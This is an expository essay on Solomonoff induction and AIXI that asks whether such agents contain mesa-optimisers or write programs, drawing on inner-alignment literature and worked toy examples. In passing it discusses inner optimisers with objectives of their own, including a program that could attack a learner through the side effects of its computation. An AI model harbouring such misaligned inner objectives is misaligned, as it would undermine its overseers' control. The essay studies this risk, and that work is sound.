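# Inner optimisation and program generation in Solomonoff-style inductive agents

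## Solomonoff induction and the agents built on it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Given the beginning of a sequence of symbols, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation by considering every computer program that could have produced that beginning. Shorter programs get more weight. As new data arrives, the theory discards programs whose output contradicts it and combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. Ray Solomonoff proposed the theory in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970.

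Solomonoff induction combines Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, with the principle, attributed to Epicurus, of keeping every explanation that fits the facts. No computer can carry it out in full, but Solomonoff thought it could still serve as a "gold standard" for judging practical methods. It is also the predictive half of AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000.

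The hypotheses in Solomonoff induction are programs, so they can search through other programs or write new ones. Whether an agent built on this theory contains such processes has some bearing on mesa-optimisation, the appearance of an optimiser inside a program or model that another process has selected. Answering this question requires a fairly exact account of how these agents work.

### Machines, programs and complexity

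A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a machine U such that for every Turing machine T there is a program, a binary string p, with U(p, x) = T(x) for all inputs x. A Python interpreter with unlimited memory is close enough to one for most purposes.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

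K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one- or two-line loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near one million, since hardly any such record has a description much shorter than itself.

Predicting an endless sequence requires programs that never halt, so the theory uses a monotone machine. The machine reads its program bit by bit from a one-way tape and writes its output to another one-way tape. It can't erase what it has written, so one can compare the output with the data as both grow.

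### The mixture

Suppose someone feeds a universal monotone machine with random bits, one toss of a fair coin for each. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program of length |p| turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), which gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the sum counts only minimal programs. If the machine has already printed x after reading p, the sum does not also count p followed by more bits. A string can have a high value either because it has a short program or because it has many programs.

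The predicted probability that the next bit is 1, given the data x so far, is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 appended.

The same idea has a second form, closer to ordinary Bayesian statistics. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, starts from any countable set of hypotheses ν, each a probability distribution over sequences, and gives each a positive prior weight w(ν). The weighted sum

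ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

is the mixture, and the predictor reads its forecasts off it. To get Solomonoff's theory one takes w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)) and lets the sum run over all lower-semicomputable semimeasures. Both halves of that phrase need unpacking. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that may leak: the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x. The leak comes from programs that print x and then fall silent for ever. "Lower-semicomputable" means that some algorithm produces better and better underestimates of the probability, rising towards the true value, without ever revealing how far there is still to go.

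There is a technical reason for using this odd-looking class. An algorithm can list all monotone machines, and therefore all these semimeasures, but no algorithm can list exactly the machines that keep printing. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents the move to the wider class as a way around a diagonal argument, because this class, unlike the class of computable distributions, contains the mixture of its own members.

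*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the usual claim that M and the mixture with weights 2^(−K) agree up to a multiplicative constant, so neither ever falls below a fixed fraction of the other. Sterkenburg reports an exact theorem: the M of any universal machine equals a mixture with some computable choice of weights, and every such mixture equals the M of some universal machine. These results justify using "hypothesis" to mean either a program or the distribution it computes. Two such mixtures can still make different predictions, because distributions that agree up to a constant factor can differ considerably in the probability they give the next bit.

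### A worked update

A toy machine has only three programs. Program A is 2 bits long and prints zeros for ever. Program B is 3 bits long and repeats 0001. Program C is 5 bits long and prints three zeros, then ones for ever. Their prior weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32.

| Program | Output | Prior weight | Share after 000 | Share after 0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000000… | 1/4 | 0.62 | 0 |
| B | 00010001… | 1/8 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
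| C | 000111… | 1/32 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

After three zeros, all three programs still fit. Their weights sum to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32 = 13/32, and the mixture gives the next bit a probability of 8/13, about 0.62, of being another zero. If the next bit is instead a 1, program A is ruled out and its weight drops to zero. The remaining weights sum to 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32, and dividing by that total gives B and C posterior weights of 0.8 and 0.2. B and C disagree about the fifth bit, so the mixture now predicts a 0 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.2. A cruder method would keep only the hypothesis with the largest posterior weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis, and would predict a 0 with certainty.

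Probabilistic hypotheses lose weight gradually. If C had been a fair coin, it would have assigned the four observed bits a probability of 1/16, so its weight would have fallen from 1/32 to 1/512, and B's share would be 64/65.

No program was added. In Sterkenburg's version of the general rule, a hypothesis's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to the symbol that just arrived, divided by the total of these products over all hypotheses. B's weight was four times C's before the surprise and still is, because both gave the surprising symbol the same probability. Leike points out that a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever the evidence. Every program that ever influences a forecast therefore has some weight before the first symbol arrives.

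### How much error the mixture can make

The main theorem of the subject follows from the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x), which holds for every hypothesis ν because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them.

A predictor's log loss is minus log2 of the probability it gave to the data, which measures its accumulated surprise in bits. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the mixture's log loss exceeds that of ν by at most log2(1/w(ν)). With weights of 2^(−K(ν)), the excess is at most K(ν) bits. Sterkenburg stresses how little this bound assumes. It holds for every sequence at every length, wherever the data came from, and it compares the mixture only with the other predictors in the pool.

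For a deterministic sequence, Leike uses the same inequality to bound the number of mistakes. Suppose the predictor always guesses the bit to which the mixture gives more probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's value on the true sequence falls by at least half. That value can never fall below 2^(−|p|), where p is a program for the sequence, so it can halve at most |p| times. A sequence with a 100-bit program can therefore cause at most 100 wrong guesses. If C is the truth in the toy case, the limit is five mistakes and the predictor makes two. It guesses the fourth and fifth bits wrong, as the mixture's value falls from 13/32 to 5/32 and then to 1/32, and guesses every later bit correctly.

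Where the source is random, even someone who knew it perfectly would make errors, and one asks how far M's probabilities lie from the true ones. Write μ for the true process. Solomonoff's bound of 1978, in the version of Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reads

Σ over all t of E[(M's probability for symbol t − μ's probability for symbol t)²] < K(μ) · ln 2 + O(1).

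E is the average over sequences drawn from μ, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the expected squared errors over an infinite future add up to at most about 693 plus that constant. Because this infinite sum is finite, the errors must shrink to zero, so M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with μ-probability 1.

This first estimate gave little information about the number of wrong guesses, which *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* set out to bound. In Leike's form of the bound, the expected number of extra errors is at most K(μ) ln 4 + √(2 · E · K(μ) · ln 16), where E is now the expected number of errors made by a perfectly informed predictor. If K(μ) = 100 and E = one million, the mixture is expected to make at most about 23,700 extra errors, or 2.4 per cent more, and this percentage keeps falling as the sequence gets longer.

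Unlike the comparison of log losses, these last two results assume realisability, meaning that the true process is among the hypotheses and has positive prior weight. Here, that requires the process to be computable. This condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Leike gives the example of a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. No program describes it exactly, but M still comes to predict it well at all but a vanishing share of steps, because there are computable biases arbitrarily close to the true one. A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows K(μ) for anything resembling the actual world. The bound also limits only the total error, not which symbols it falls on.

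### Incomputability, the choice of machine and the cut-off inductor

Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually print x. Some programs run on without printing anything more, and Turing's halting problem rules out any general test for whether a silent program will print again. M(x) can still be approximated from below by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p prints x. The forecast is harder to approximate because it is a quotient of two such numbers, and it can rise or fall as the estimates of both increase. Sterkenburg proves that the forecasts are only limit-computable, which means that the approximations converge to the correct value, but a user who stops the computation early does not know whether the current forecast is too high or too low, or whether another hour of computing would improve it.

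Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each next bit is one to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never does better than guessing on it.

M also depends on the choice of universal machine. The usual reply cites the invariance theorem, under which the values of K on two machines differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But this constant can be arbitrarily large. Neth compares an endless run of zeros with ten zeros followed by endless ones. The run of zeros has the shorter program in Python, but a suitably contrived universal machine reverses the order, and M on that machine may well predict a 1 after ten zeros. With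 enough data, the forecasts of all such M almost surely converge. Neth objects that computable approximations have no such guarantee. By Putnam's argument, each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and their disagreement may then last forever.

The obvious way to make Solomonoff induction computable is to limit program length and running time. A cut-off inductor admits only programs of at most L bits that run for at most T steps, and is otherwise unchanged. Its pool has fewer than 2^(L+1) programs, so a computer can run them all and add up their weights. This limit is about two billion programs for L = 30 and about 2.5 × 10^30 for L = 100. The comparison of log losses still holds, as it does for any pool of programs. The inductor's total log loss is at most about that of the best program in the pool plus that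 program's length in bits. The comparison does not cover programs even slightly too long or too slow to be included. The speed prior instead keeps slow programs but divides each one's weight by its running time. Leike states error bounds for it that cover processes whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time.

### AIXI

AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. They are again weighted by length, and their mixture predicts what would follow from any course of action. AIXI chooses its actions by searching a tree of possible futures. Where the environment moves, it averages over the possible responses using the mixture's probabilities. Where the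 agent moves, it takes the action with the highest resulting value. The value at the root is the largest total reward it can expect. With two actions and two possible responses, the tree has about a million leaves at a depth of ten cycles and about a trillion at twenty. By construction, AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts it. AIXI is even further from being computable than its predictor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the mixture is lower-semicomputable and the agent is not. Leike shows that no computation converges on AIXI even in the limit, though one can converge on agents that come arbitrarily close to it in value. He also shows that the choice of universal machine can do far more harm here than in pure prediction, because an unlucky choice can make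 the agent misbehave drastically. AIXI thus explicitly searches over actions, but this search does not change the set of programs.

### Where the theory stands, and the question it leaves

Opinion on the value of this work remains divided, and Sterkenburg is sceptical. He accepts the theorems but concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, because no method can be both universal and computable. He doubts that the preference for short programs matters to the proofs, which need only the fact that a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as each term. He also finds the advice to "approximate" the ideal nearly empty, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and cut-offs. In his view, every real learning method has its own restrictive assumptions, and one learns more by studying those.

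Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend Solomonoff induction in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They grant that simplicity depends on the language of description, and propose measuring a program's length on a machine with access to everything the predictor already has, which they call an "information vantage point". For example, the text of *Hamlet* takes a long program to produce on a bare computer, but a reader who owns a copy can specify it in a few words. They prove that, relative to such a vantage point, another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. They also see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

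The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about how much of it applies to real systems. Sterkenburg's caution on that point seems right. Programs are short only relative to a particular universal machine, so any claim that short programs tend to have some property is relative to that machine too. A result about M also needs further argument before it can be applied to a cut-off inductor, let alone a neural network. M is still useful to reason about within those limits, because its definition specifies exactly what the hypotheses are and how data affect them.

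The question of whether an agent of this kind contains a process that searches for or writes programs combines three questions that can have different answers.

Does the updating rule create programs? In the toy case it multiplied some weights and divided by their sum.

The weighted sum includes every program a universal machine can run, so some of the programs in it create other programs, as compilers, theorem provers and learning algorithms do. These programs matter only if they are ever short enough, and accurate enough, to hold a noticeable share of the mixture.

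A bounded machine can do without such a process if it runs every program on its list, as the cut-off inductor does. A machine that lacks the compute to run 10^30 programs has to get its candidates in some other way.

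## What counts as optimising, generating and containing a program

Whether a Solomonoff-style agent contains something that optimises, or something that writes programs, depends on which cases those terms cover. A bottle cap, a thermostat and a chess engine each bring about a particular result, but only the chess engine compares alternatives before it acts. Similarly, a counter that prints every string of bits in order will eventually print every program, but we would not normally say that it writes programs.

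### Optimising

The term "mesa-optimisation" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent, which trains most neural networks, qualifies because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters for ones with a low error. A planning algorithm also qualifies, since it searches through plans.

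The definition concerns how a system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no algorithm. The optimiser is the designer, who searched through possible shapes for one that would work. Most image classifiers aren't optimisers either. Training has optimised them for accuracy, but they label pictures without searching for anything.

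When one optimiser produces another, Hubinger and colleagues call the first the base optimiser and the second a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The base optimiser selects among possible systems by the base objective, and the mesa-optimiser selects among its own possible outputs by the mesa-objective. They compare this to evolution, which selects organisms for reproductive fitness. Plants mostly carry out responses that evolution has already selected, but humans also make plans, and their aims differ from reproductive fitness, for example when they decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

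A mesa-optimiser in this sense is a whole model that runs a search algorithm, not a small agent inside the model. Mesa-optimisation occurs when a model is trained for a task other than optimising, such as prediction, and an internal search turns out to help with that task. When engineers train a system for the task of optimising, the term is meta-optimisation.

Hubinger defended this focus on internal structure in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. If every maze in a training set has a green arrow at its exit, a system that heads for exits and a system that heads for green arrows behave identically in those mazes and differ only when the arrow is somewhere else. The training data can't favour one over the other, so estimating which one training will produce requires knowing how each works and which kind of mechanism the training method tends to find. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected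 that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and that researchers can say little about the insides of neural networks. Hubinger agreed with both points but did not think behaviour alone could answer the question.

Solomonoff induction avoids the second difficulty, because its hypotheses are programs and one can follow what a program does step by step. But it now matters, as it did not earlier, whether a hypothesis is treated as a program or as the probability distribution that the program computes. If the data consist of a thousand mazes, each followed by its shortest route, one program might find every route by trying paths and comparing their lengths, while another stores the thousand routes and prints them. Both give the same output, so they compute the same distribution as far as these data go, but only the first is an optimiser. The two programs start with different weights in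 the mixture if their lengths differ, and updating on these data leaves the ratio of those weights unchanged.

### Broader and narrower definitions

Some researchers use "search" for general problem-solving, in which a method takes a description of any problem from a wide class and returns a solution that scores well. Trying every option is the crudest way to do this. The A* algorithm, a standard method for finding routes, uses estimates of the remaining distance to skip most of the map. People working on a hard problem may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and devote the rest of their effort to subproblems and analogies. Critics find this usage too broad. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, computes the answer without evaluating any candidates, and it seems strange to call that a search. Defenders reply that Gauss–Jordan elimination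 doesn't count because it solves only one narrow kind of problem.

A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. A brute-force Sudoku solver meets the 2019 definition because it fills in grids until one satisfies the rules, but it can only solve Sudoku. A good mathematician solves many kinds of problems while enumerating very few candidate solutions. The narrower definition is easier to check against the text of a program, whereas generality has more to do with how much a search could accomplish once the program contains one.

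Demski (2019) makes a different complaint in *Selection vs Control*, where he proposes splitting the notion of an optimiser in two. He illustrates the split with examples but doesn't define it formally. Someone who uses selection to find the hottest point in a region measures many points and returns the hottest. A heat-seeking missile has only one flight, so it can't do this. It uses control instead, turning towards more heat at every moment and changing its own situation as it goes. Demski observes that the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues covers selection and rules out control, and he doubts that this was obviously the right choice. His doubt matters for the hypotheses in a mixture because a program could use feedback to steer towards some state of affairs without ever comparing two options. Hubinger and colleagues concede something similar in a footnote. They assume that a system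 that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

Programs that learn are harder to classify. Large language models pick up patterns from the text in front of them without any change to their parameters, and researchers disputed in 2025 whether this makes them mesa-optimisers. Some held that the term fits because induction is a restricted type of optimisation, and that it implies no goals. Others held that it suggests an agent, and preferred "mesa-induction" for learning that only forms accurate expectations. The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, because a learner with limited time has to choose what to compute next, and that is already a choice of action. Even so, "inner learner" seems the better term, because a program can learn well without having an objective beyond its next prediction, so evidence of learning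 is not evidence of a further objective.

### Generating

"Generating a program" can mean at least three activities. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts lists of numbers.

A counter that prints 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on is an example of blind enumeration. It will eventually print a sorting program, but nothing in the output identifies it. If the shortest sorting program has 200 bits, it is one of about 3 × 10^60 strings of at most that length, and stating its position in the list takes about 200 bits, as many as writing the program itself.

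A teacher who runs thirty students' programs on some test lists and keeps the fastest is choosing a program that already existed.

A student who wrote one of those submissions was constructing a program, because the requirement that the output be sorted guided each line they wrote.

These activities can combine. If someone connects the counter to a test that stops at the first string that sorts correctly, the combined system produces a program that meets a specification, although neither part does so alone. This is far too slow to be practical, since going through every string up to 200 bits at a billion strings a second would take about 10^44 years. But it shows that choosing a program and constructing one differ less as the pool of candidates grows. Picking a particular 200-bit string out of all possible ones means determining 200 bits, just as writing it does.

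A practical test for construction is to change the criterion and see whether the process produces a different program. The student passes this test because they would write a different program if the assignment were to reverse the lists, but the counter fails because it prints the same strings in the same order whatever the criterion.

### Containing

In the weakest sense, a Solomonoff mixture contains every program, including every chess engine. But a 1,000-bit program starts with a weight of only about 10^(−301).

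A program can be included in the sum that defines M(x) without ever being run, because the sum has its value whether or not a machine computes it. A cut-off inductor, however, executes every program in its pool, so any searches those programs carry out physically take place.

A program that runs may have almost no posterior weight. The relative weights of two programs change only through differences in their log loss, so a program 100 bits longer than another matches its weight only once the shorter program has accumulated 100 bits more log loss. Most programs contradict the data early and end up with a weight of exactly zero.

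Even a program with considerable weight may leave the forecast unchanged. Let w be a hypothesis's posterior weight, p the probability it gives to the next symbol being 1, and q the probability that the rest of the mixture gives. The forecast is

w · p + (1 − w) · q.

Without the hypothesis the forecast would be q, so the hypothesis moves the forecast by w · |p − q|, which is never more than w. In the toy machine of the previous section, program C had a weight of 1/13 after three zeros. C predicted a 1 with certainty and the other two programs together gave it a probability of 1/3, so C moved the forecast by about 0.05. If the others had agreed with C, it would not have moved the forecast. In a predictor that uses only the best hypothesis, C would have had no influence at this stage, whatever it predicted.

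A program with no weight can still have effects if it is run, through the physical side effects of its computation. A participant in the discussion under Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post about protecting a Bayesian learner from inner optimisers, raised the case of a program that attacks this way and not through its output. The case arises for cut-off inductors and other real machines, but not for the abstract sum.

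Programs can also run inside other programs. For example, a hypothesis might simulate a computer that sorts lists. The sorting routine is then in the mixture both as a separate hypothesis and as part of the simulation. The separate hypothesis has a weight set by its length and by how well its output fits the data, while the routine inside the simulation has no weight of its own and depends on the simulation's. If the data aren't sorted lists, the routine will lose its weight as a separate hypothesis, but the simulation that includes it may predict very well.

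### Why exact updating creates no programs

The theory fixes the set of hypotheses, each of which is a program, before any data arrive. Exact updating neither adds programs to this set nor rewrites them. It only rescales their weights, and a weight of zero stays at zero, so the programs with positive weight after a million symbols are a subset of those that had it at the start.

These premises hold by definition in the ideal theory. The premise that the set of hypotheses is fixed fails for machines that can't list all their hypotheses in advance and have to construct new ones as they run.

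Some hypotheses change a good deal as the data come in, but their own instructions cause the change, not the weights attached to them. A program can store what it reads, write code into its own memory and then run that code, so that after a thousand symbols it behaves quite differently from how it did at the start. Given the same input, it would have written the same code even if it had never been assigned a weight.

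A more serious objection is that nobody can approximate M without producing programs. The usual approximation from below has to run all programs in turn, so it generates programs as a counter generates numbers. But it doesn't construct them, because the list would be the same whether the data were weather records or the text of a novel.

The method does test each program against the data, though, and a counter with a test was enough to produce a sorting program on request. But the search for a sorting program returns the program that passes, while the approximation of M adds that program's weight to a total, continues, and produces a number. A cut-off inductor needs perhaps one extra line of code to search for the single best hypothesis, by keeping the program with the largest weight found so far and replacing it whenever a better one appears. That procedure has a space of candidates and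 an explicit objective, and it returns the candidate that scores best, so it is an optimiser in the 2019 sense and its product is a program. Cohen describes an intermediate learner that collects a group of the highest-weighted models and uses all of them to calculate its probabilities.

Bayes' rule also solves an optimisation problem of its own, though the solution is not a program. Let q be any way of dividing a total weight of 1 among the hypotheses, and consider the quantity

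Σ q(ν) · log2(1/ν(x)) + Σ q(ν) · log2(q(ν)/w(ν)).

The first sum is the average log loss of the hypotheses under q. The second is a penalty for moving weight away from the prior. Together they equal the average, under q, of log2[q(ν) / (w(ν) · ν(x))]. This average is smallest when q is the posterior, with q(ν) proportional to w(ν) · ν(x). In the toy case after 0001, the posterior shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give 2.68 bits, while putting all the weight on the best program gives 3 bits. Exact updating therefore finds the best division of weight, but it does so by a formula, much as Gauss–Jordan elimination does, without trying any worse division first.

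### Selection without creation

Mesa-optimisation could still occur in a Solomonoff mixture, because a base optimiser doesn't have to create the things it selects. An employer who hires from a fixed list of applicants didn't create any of them, but may hire one who has plans of their own.

Cohen's post presents a Bayesian learner that imitates a human demonstrator and asks the demonstrator for help when plausible models disagree. Hubinger at first objected that Cohen had assumed the whole problem away by supposing that the trained model was a perfect Bayesian, when real training produces a neural network that might be doing anything. Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian updating was the optimisation procedure in this setting. It selects among models of the demonstrator, some of which can themselves be optimisers, and it can select the wrong one. Hubinger then withdrew the objection, because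 he had taken the Bayesian learner to be the trained model when it stood for the training process. He still thought that most of the danger in practice comes from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference.

Shah's point seems right. The definition of mesa-optimisation requires a process that favours some systems over others by a criterion, and a selected system that searches. Bayesian updating favours programs that give the data a high probability, and can do so until only one is left. In the toy case, the fifth symbol eliminates either B or C, leaving all the weight on the other, and the mixture then behaves exactly like a search that has returned that program. Updating creates no programs, but that fact doesn't settle which programs end up determining the predictions.

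Hubinger's misreading is also instructive, because a Bayesian mixture can represent either a training process or the computation inside a trained model. In the first case, its hypotheses are the candidates for being mesa-optimisers. In the second, the updating rule is part of the trained model, and the hypotheses are one level further down.

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about what "inner alignment" should mean. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the phrase for the problem of making a mesa-optimiser's objective match the base objective. In the discussion, Hubinger leaned towards using it for a wider problem, that nobody can guarantee what sort of model a training process will produce. One critic replied that models containing no optimiser also fail on unfamiliar data, and that using one name for both problems makes them harder to tell apart. Another participant held that inner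 alignment is a problem even for a perfect Bayesian, and that the shortage of good mathematical models of deep learning is a separate matter. The narrower usage is more helpful for questions about Solomonoff induction, because the mixture's definition specifies the selecting process and the remaining uncertainty is about what that process selects.

### Planning

AIXI's planner is an optimiser because it searches through a tree of possible futures. But people designed it to search and gave it its objective, so it is not a mesa-optimiser. Whether a mesa-optimiser could arise within the planning is a separate question.

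Cohen doesn't think the worry about inner optimisers extends to ideal planning. He divides intelligent agency into prediction and planning, and traces the original worry to prediction, where an inner optimiser might take over an idealised Bayesian reasoner. Ideal planning, he argues, is a complete search of the tree, and nothing in it could make the result differ from the plan that is best according to the predictions. He adds that he isn't sure what an inner optimiser in a perfect planner would mean.

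The structure of the tree supports Cohen's argument. Every value in it is either an average or a maximum of the values below, so once the predictions and rewards are given, the rest is arithmetic. The mixture used for prediction, by contrast, consists of programs that have their own internal workings and gain influence by fitting the data. An exhaustive planner has no such components, but one that saves computation might. If it explores only the branches that a trained network rates as promising, then some process selected that network, and Cohen's argument no longer covers the planner.

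Planning can also occur inside the hypotheses. In Cohen's learner, the hypotheses are policies, or rules for choosing actions. One commenter constructed an example in which every candidate policy searches a tree of futures for the actions that maximise its own reward function. The search is as exhaustive as AIXI's, but it happens inside the programs that the learner is choosing among.

A planner can also create programs through its actions. Suppose an agent like AIXI controls the keyboard of an ordinary computer and receives a reward for each list that the computer sorts correctly. One thing it can do is type a text of 100 characters. With 64 symbols on the keyboard, there are 64^100 such texts, or about 4 × 10^180, and an exhaustive planner evaluates them all. Some are sorting programs, and typing one would probably earn more reward than sorting the lists by hand. The agent would then write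 a program to meet a criterion, and with a different reward it would write a different program. If the task required it, the program could itself be a planner or a learning algorithm.

This is construction in the full sense, and it is the clearest case of an AIXI-like agent writing programs. The resulting program is part of the environment. It has no weight in the mixture and enters the agent's predictions only as one more thing to predict. Hubinger and colleagues generally have in mind a base optimiser that is a straightforward algorithm, not an intelligent agent that decides to build another, though they note that some of their considerations apply there too. The case does not refute Cohen either, because the planner picks the program for its predicted effect on reward. If the program then works against that reward, the cause, bad luck aside, is that the mixture mispredicted what the program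 would do.

### Test cases

A simulated world is the most awkward case for these definitions. Suppose a hypothesis computes the physics of a world in which people evolve and write software. The physics advances from one state to the next without comparing anything, but the people search for solutions and construct programs. Whether the whole hypothesis is a mesa-optimiser depends on which part of that world it outputs. If it outputs the temperature in an uninhabited valley, nobody's search determines the output, so the hypothesis contains optimisers but is not one. If it outputs symbols that the inhabitants choose for a purpose, their search selects the output by their objective, and the hypothesis fits the definition reasonably well.

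A lookup table can match a solver's output exactly without being an optimiser, because any search that produced the answers finished before the table existed. A thermostat is a controller because it acts to reach a target, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't evaluate alternatives. The table below uses the 2019 definition of an optimiser and counts a system as writing programs only if it constructs them to meet a criterion.

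| Case | Is it an optimiser? | Does it write programs? | How a mixture could contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | As a hypothesis, with a weight that shrinks as the table gets longer |
| Thermostat | No, though it is a controller | No | As a hypothesis, or as an object in a simulated world |
| Brute-force Sudoku solver | Yes, over filled-in grids | No | As a hypothesis, or as a routine inside one |
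| Simulated world with programmers | Only if the inhabitants' choices determine its output | Yes, through the programmers | As a hypothesis; the software written inside it has no weight of its own |
| The mixture | Not in the strict sense, though it can act as a base optimiser | No | It is the whole, and every program is a member |
| Search for the single best hypothesis | Yes, over programs | Yes, by trying every program within its limits | As a separate procedure run on the same weights, or as a routine inside a hypothesis |

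## Why short predictive programs can contain a search

A searching program can affect a Solomonoff forecast only if it has a noticeable share of the weight, so it has to be short as well as accurate. Many searching programs are short, because stating a test often takes fewer bits than writing out what passes it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages, but a list of the best move in every position would be too long for any library to hold.

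### The compression argument

Let R be a program that reads any string and answers yes or no in a finite time. List all strings in order of length, and let x be the first one that R accepts. Then

K(x) ≤ K(R) + c,

where c is a constant that depends on the universal machine and not on R or x. To prove this, one writes a program that generates strings in order, runs R on each and prints the first that R accepts. Apart from the description of R, this program is only a loop, and c is the length of the loop. The length of x doesn't matter. If R takes 500 bits and the loop takes 100, then K(x) is at most 600 even if x is a million bits long, though the program may have to test about 2^1,000,001 strings to find it.

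This saves bits only if the test is demanding, because to print the k-th string that R accepts, the program must also contain k, which takes at least about log2(k) bits for a typical k. A test for equal numbers of zeros and ones, for example, accepts so many strings that giving a string's position in the list takes almost as many bits as writing the string out. The inequality guarantees that a short searching program exists, but it is only an upper bound, so an even shorter program may compute x directly.

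Since the mixture M does not penalise running time, a 600-bit program has the same prior weight whether it runs for a second or for longer than the age of the universe. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) points out that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) proves a related result about problem-solving, that without a penalty for time, brute force gives optimal results with no learning. If a task comes with an automatic check on proposed answers, a system can try possible answers until one passes.

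Hubinger and colleagues apply the compression argument to policies. Base optimisers tend to favour simple models, and a search is a compressed form of a complicated policy because the model stores a way of finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. In their example, the training environment contains a single maze. If the maze is complicated enough, listing every turn takes more bits than a general method for finding paths, so a base optimiser that selects for short programs may find one that solves all mazes. They don't expect compression to favour search on every task. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and a classifier trained on random noise has no structure to compress.

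They also argue that variety favours search. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy, and the base optimiser can do P bits of optimisation in total. Finding a model that itself does x bits of search in each situation uses up f(x) of these, and the base optimiser has to spread the rest over all N situations. The optimisation applied to each situation is then

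(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, only the first term shrinks. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For Solomonoff induction, the corresponding calculation compares program lengths. Storing N answers of b bits each takes N · b bits, while a search program takes s bits for any N, so the search program is shorter once N exceeds s/b.

The argument is also stronger for Solomonoff induction than for neural networks. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so it may never reach a mesa-optimiser if the intermediate versions perform badly. Solomonoff induction gives a searching program its weight in the mixture from the start.

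### The shortest tour through twenty points

Suppose a simple formula places 20 points on a map, then another 20, and so on. For each set, the data stream gives the order in which the shortest closed tour visits the points. If the starting point is fixed and direction doesn't matter, there are 19!/2 possible tours, or about 6 × 10^16, so specifying one takes about 56 bits.

One hypothesis contains the formula for placing the points, a loop that checks every tour, and an instruction to print the shortest. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits. A simpler, 200-bit hypothesis treats all tours as equally likely and has a log loss of about 56 bits per tour. It has more weight than the searching program through the first 14 tours, but after the 15th the searching program has tens of billions of times as much. A rule of thumb such as "go to the nearest unvisited point" would stay ahead of the searching program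 for longer. If it took 600 bits and had a log loss of 15 bits per tour, the searching program would overtake it at the 27th. Any hypothesis that loses bits at a steady rate eventually has less weight than one that is always right.

Dynamic programming is a faster exact method. It finds the shortest route through each small group of points and uses these results to do the same for larger groups. For 20 points, this takes roughly 20² × 2^20 steps, or 4 × 10^8. But the program is longer than the brute-force one. If it is 300 bits longer, it has 2^(−300) of the brute-force program's weight, and since both programs always predict correctly, no amount of data will change that ratio. M's predictions therefore come almost entirely from the brute-force program, which would take nearly two years to find each shortest tour, even checking a billion tours a second. The brute-force program is a mesa-optimiser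 by the 2019 definition, because it compares possible tours by length and prints the shortest.

### Charging for time

A cut-off inductor with a limit of 10^12 steps excludes the brute-force program, which needs 6 × 10^16 steps to print the first tour. It doesn't exclude the dynamic programming version, which can print about 2,400 tours within the limit. Dynamic programming is also a search, because it compares partial routes and keeps the shorter ones. In this case, the cut-off therefore replaces one mesa-optimiser with another.

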